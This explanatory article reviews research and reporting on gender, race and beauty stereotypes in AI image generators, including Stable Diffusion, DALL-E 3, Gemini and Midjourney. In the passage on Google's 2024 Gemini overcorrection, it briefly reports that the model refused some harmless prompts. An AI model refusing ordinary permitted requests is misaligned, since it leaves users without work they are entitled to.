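The usual explanation for the stereotypes is the training data. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Post that the data contains more material from the "global north", meaning the world's richer countries. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion images and captions. Software gathered the links from many websites, and nobody reviewed them first. Nicoletti argued that the web is more skewed than the world it depicts, so a model can learn a stronger bias than society's.

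Skewed data explains only part of the stereotyping, because a model that reproduced its data exactly would also reproduce the exceptions. FlowingData's *National identity stereotypes through generative ai* (2024) quotes Rest of World's explanation that image generators look for patterns and often discard outliers in favor of the dominant trend. If 70% of the pictures captioned "doctor" showed men, a model that kept the proportions would draw a man seven times in ten, but one that discarded outliers could draw a man nearly every time. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) supports this explanation, finding that some biases were stronger in the pictures made by Stable Diffusion, the model the Post used, than in its training data.

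Filtering training data can worsen bias. DALL-E 2 generated fewer images of women after OpenAI filtered out sexual and violent images. Stability AI says it also filtered pornography out of LAION's data. This may have had a similar effect on Stable Diffusion, but none of this reporting compares the model with and without the filter. Removing nudity also doesn't add images of women as judges.

Sourojit Ghosh of the University of Washington, who worked on a separate study of Stable Diffusion, doubted that "better" data would solve the problem. In a press release quoted by GeekWire, he said that the model links "person" with "man" largely because people have used the two words interchangeably for generations. His argument concerns the source of the data's bias. A developer could still choose or relabel pictures to weaken the link, though most existing captions would reinforce it.

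### The companies' replies

Stability AI told Bloomberg that all AI models have biases "representative of the datasets they are trained on". That explanation is at best incomplete if the model exaggerates what is in the data. The company also said that publishing its models openly would help others find solutions. It planned to train models on data from particular countries and cultures, but had not begun by June 2023. Rayid Ghani, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News that blaming the dataset is an excuse. He argued that programmers choose good code to build on, so they could choose good pictures too. Tiku had said something similar about DALL-E 2 a year earlier. Midjourney did not respond to Rest of World's requests for comment.

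OpenAI gave the fullest account. It admitted that DALL-E 3 has a Western slant and tends to draw young white women, and said that these biases resembled those of DALL-E 2. Since the DALL-E family did best in PetaPixel's rerun, this is another reason to attribute its good results to corrections added on top of the underlying model.

ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt before sending it to DALL-E 3. To reduce stereotypes, OpenAI adjusted the instructions for this step so that ChatGPT would describe a wider range of people when the user left the details open. In one of the company's examples, the prompt "a portrait of a veterinarian" produced more varied people after the change.

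OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well they followed its idea of good behavior, though the scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The adjusted instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second round of rewriting by another language model raised it as high as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. It also warned that rewriting could depart from what a user meant. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that aren't human.

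A small change of wording could prevent the correction. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", ChatGPT expanded the prompt to begin with "a diverse group", though slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed much diversity. When they asked for only "rich people", ChatGPT didn't mention diversity in the expanded prompt, and the pictures showed little of it.

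They then made 20 pictures of "a successful person", and all 20 showed what looked like a young white man. If the system drew men and women equally often, it would draw 20 men out of 20 about once in a million attempts, so this sample is enough to rule out an even split. None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, so the image model had filled them in. OpenAI's statement that DALL-E 3 tends to draw women is evidently true only on average, since asking for a successful person switched the default to men.

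Pushing harder against stereotypes caused a different failure. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google paused the tool's generation of images of people. Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, had told the Post in its November 2023 article that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" with whatever drew the most attention. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Baumann, 2026) found that the prompt-rewriting step itself added cultural stereotypes in DALL-E 3 and two newer systems.

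## What larger studies of image generators have found since

Academic researchers had documented many of the same stereotypes a year before the Post did. Pratyusha Kalluri, whom the Post quoted, was a lead author of *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a photo of the face of a nurse" and made 100 images for each. Software labeled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the US were white. It labeled all of the nurses, flight attendants and housekeepers as women. The labeling software, CLIP, is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so people might have labeled the images differently.

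Asking for the opposite of a stereotype often didn't help. Most pictures for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin. OpenAI's safeguards gave DALL-E's pictures of workers a range of skin tones, but the system drew a more worn-down house for an African man than for an American man.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether newer models stereotype less. They made 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. They used 20 jobs and five prompt wordings, and each version produced 20 images for each combination of job and wording. DeepFace software then labeled every face as a man or a woman. Women's share of those jobs averages about 50% in US labor statistics, so a generator that matched the workforce would draw men about half the time.

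| Version | Men in the images | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall of women, 10 historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

Stable Diffusion XL, the version the Post used in 2023, was the most skewed of the four. Version 3 Medium improved mainly in jobs held mostly by women. Men made up 71% to 80% of the social workers in the earlier versions and 45% in 3 Medium, compared with 18% of real social workers. In the ten historically male jobs, the averages imply that 3 Medium underrepresented women by about 15 points, slightly more than version 1.5 did. Men made up 98% of its pilots, up from 80% to 88% in the earlier versions.

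DeepFace was trained mostly on photographs of real people and may misread generated faces. One of the researchers checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the software on 48. Errors at that rate couldn't produce gaps of 20 points or more, though 50 images are too few to show whether the software is less accurate for images of some jobs.

Some of the job categories also cover very different jobs. The workforce figure for "cleaner", 46% women, averages janitors (29%) and housekeepers (89%). Women were only 8% to 20% of the cleaners the models drew, which is too few by any of these figures. The comparison for "scientist" is less clear. Women are 48% of scientists overall but only about 20% of physicists, and they were between 1% and 18% of the scientists the models drew. The most balanced version, at 18%, was nearly accurate if "scientist" suggests a physicist.

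The results also shifted with the wording of the prompt. The share of men in images of a given job typically varied by about 10 percentage points between wordings in version 1.5 and 13 in 3 Medium. Some of that variation could be chance, because each wording had only 20 images per job.

### What 20 images can show

When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person", all 20 images showed men. If the system's true rate were 83%, the chance of getting 20 men would be 0.83 to the 20th power, or about 2.4%. That is roughly the cutoff for a standard 95% margin of error, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 100%.

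But an all-male batch doesn't always show a distortion. About 91% of US pilots are men, so a generator that matched the workforce exactly would still produce only men in about 15% of 20-image batches.

Results near the middle are less certain still. The usual approximation, where p is the measured share and n is the number of images, is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. A result of 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points in either direction with 20 images, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400.

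Gupta and Brown also used OpenAI's GPT-image-1 to generate 20 images for each of five jobs. Of its 20 programmers, 16 were men, compared with at least 97% of Stable Diffusion's. With only 20 images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so OpenAI's model probably draws more female programmers, but it's unclear how many more.

### The dispute over amplification

Gupta and Brown call the difference between a model's output and workforce figures an "amplification gap". It measures the combined effect of the training data and the model, since a model that exactly reproduced skewed training data would also have a gap. To find out whether the model adds bias of its own, researchers have to compare its output with its training data.

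Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public. They generated 500 images for each of four prompts and 62 jobs, and compared them with training images whose captions mentioned the same job. Their measure was:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is how much further the percentage of women is from 50% in the generated images than in the training images. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers, which is 25 points from an even split, and in 10% of the generated ones, which is 40 points from it, so the amplification was 15 points. The average across jobs and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

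But almost 60% of the captions gave the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions gave it for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones. A prompt for a "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions without a gender, which mostly belong to pictures of men. Among the engineers whose captions gave no gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

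The measured amplification fell as the researchers made the comparison fairer:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Only those that don't give a gender | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar to the prompts and without a gender | 4.35 points |
| Any that mention the job, reused word for word as prompts | 0.68 points |

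The last figure understates the amplification because many of the reused captions specified a man or a woman, and the model nearly always generated the gender specified. For reused captions that gave no gender, the amplification was 2.05 points.

Most of the apparent amplification came from comparing training captions with prompts that were worded differently, though some remained unexplained. This weakens the theory that image generators exaggerate their data by discarding outliers, at least for gender and jobs in these early models. It doesn't affect Bloomberg's finding about female judges, because Bloomberg compared the images with the workforce rather than the training data. It also doesn't help someone who types a short prompt and gets only men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people use.

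### Opposite defaults at Google and OpenAI

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with prompts that didn't mention jobs. Balestri asked each system for photorealistic pictures using four descriptions that most people would consider interchangeable. Each system made 400 images per description, for a total of 3,200, and DeepFace again labeled the faces.

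| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| An individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| A person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Each figure is based on 400 images, so chance can't explain the differences between wordings. Averaging the two systems would be misleading, because they have strong biases in opposite directions but their combined share of women, 61.5%, looks fairly balanced.

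DeepFace labeled about 96% of the people in Gemini's images and 97% of those in GPT's as white. It labeled no one as Black in Gemini's 1,600 images and 38 people as Black in GPT's 1,600. The "white" label covers a wide range of skin tones. About 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest types on the Fitzpatrick scale, while 71% of Gemini's faces for "a person" had type 3 or 4 skin. Makeup and lighting may account for part of that difference.

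Balestri suggested that Gemini draws so many women because Google overcorrected for a male bias in the training data. He examined only the pictures, so he couldn't test this. If he is right, the correction evidently did not extend to race.

### Correction and overcorrection

Google had overcorrected before, when it added an image generator to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and tuned it to show a range of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, explained that the tuning made no exception for prompts that clearly called for particular people. This is why Gemini drew its diverse German soldiers. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

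Google paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff the release was unacceptable, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Meta's image generator had a similar problem and drew racially diverse Founding Fathers.

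A system that adds diversity to every prompt ignores context, as does one that always draws white men. Baum and Villasenor note that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo need different mixes of people, so a developer can't fix the problem with one target for all prompts. In August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again generate people, starting with paying users in English. The company had improved its tests and used a newer model, according to its *New in Gemini*.

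Bias corrections can also fail when the prompt's wording changes. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, 2026) tested a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been further trained to reduce bias. With ordinary job prompts, it drew men 49% of the time. The researchers then had a language model write more descriptive prompts that didn't mention gender, and used signals from inside the image generator to steer the prompts toward wording that produced more men. Those prompts raised the share to 76%. The method searches for bad cases, so 76% isn't typical, but the language model's prompts produced men 59% of the time even without steering.

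### Beauty in 27 systems

The Post's later article on beautiful women did not compare generated faces with real ones. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared 51,300 faces generated by 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026 with 89,435 photographs of real people. Most prompts named a job, a sex and an ethnic group or nationality, and none mentioned looks.

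The two main software measures of attractiveness each scored 24 of the 27 systems above the photographs. The researchers also had 550 American adults rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 systems with enough rated images averaged between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher.

Human ratings and software scores differed on whether newer versions produce faces closer in attractiveness to those in photographs. In the software scores, Midjourney's attractiveness advantage over photographs shrank by more than half between versions 6 and 8, but in the human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. For OpenAI, the human ratings showed only a small decline, from 2.06 points for GPT Image 1.5 to 1.81 for GPT Image 2. The human ratings are better evidence of how attractive people find the faces, since the software scores matched them only moderately well.

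The software consistently gave its lowest scores to faces from prompts for Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian people. Such software may be biased, so the researchers also used it on the photographs. On the primary measure, a five-point scale, white faces scored 0.23 points higher than Black faces in photographs and 0.61 points higher in generated images. A constant bias in the software would have produced the same gap in both, though the software might still respond differently to the same styling on different faces.

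In a separate experiment, 570 American adults evaluated job applicants. Everyone saw the same 12 real candidates alongside eight other profiles. When those eight had AI-generated faces, participants advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% when the eight had unedited photographs. But the researchers had chosen AI faces with high attractiveness ratings, so typical AI-generated faces may have less effect. The two sets of faces also differed in polish and ethnicity, so attractiveness may not fully explain the gap.

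### Which concerns have eased

Image generators' tendency to draw men in most jobs has eased more than the other problems that reporters raised in 2023, though the evidence is limited. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium dates from 2024, and Gupta and Brown lacked the hardware to test later versions. GPT-image-1 was tested only in a 100-image trial.

The bias toward white faces persists. DeepFace labeled as white 56.7% of the workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 62.0% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Balestri's test found even higher shares in major commercial systems in 2026, but it used different prompts, so the difference doesn't show a trend.

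Racial differences in beauty scores grew in some companies' newer models and shrank in others'. On the main software measure, the gap between white and Nigerian faces grew from 0.74 points in GPT Image 1.5 to 0.98 in GPT Image 2, but fell from 0.87 in Midjourney 6 to 0.73 in Midjourney 8. It more than doubled between the first and second generations of FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs.

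Stereotypes about places and objects are harder to assess. Bianchi and colleagues found that 99% of the front doors Stable Diffusion generated resembled its North American doors more than its Asian or African ones. None of the three large 2026 studies tested homes or objects, so they can't show whether current systems still put guns in pictures of Iraqi toys. But Baumann found that prompt rewriting adds cultural stereotypes in newer systems, which suggests that this kind of problem persists.
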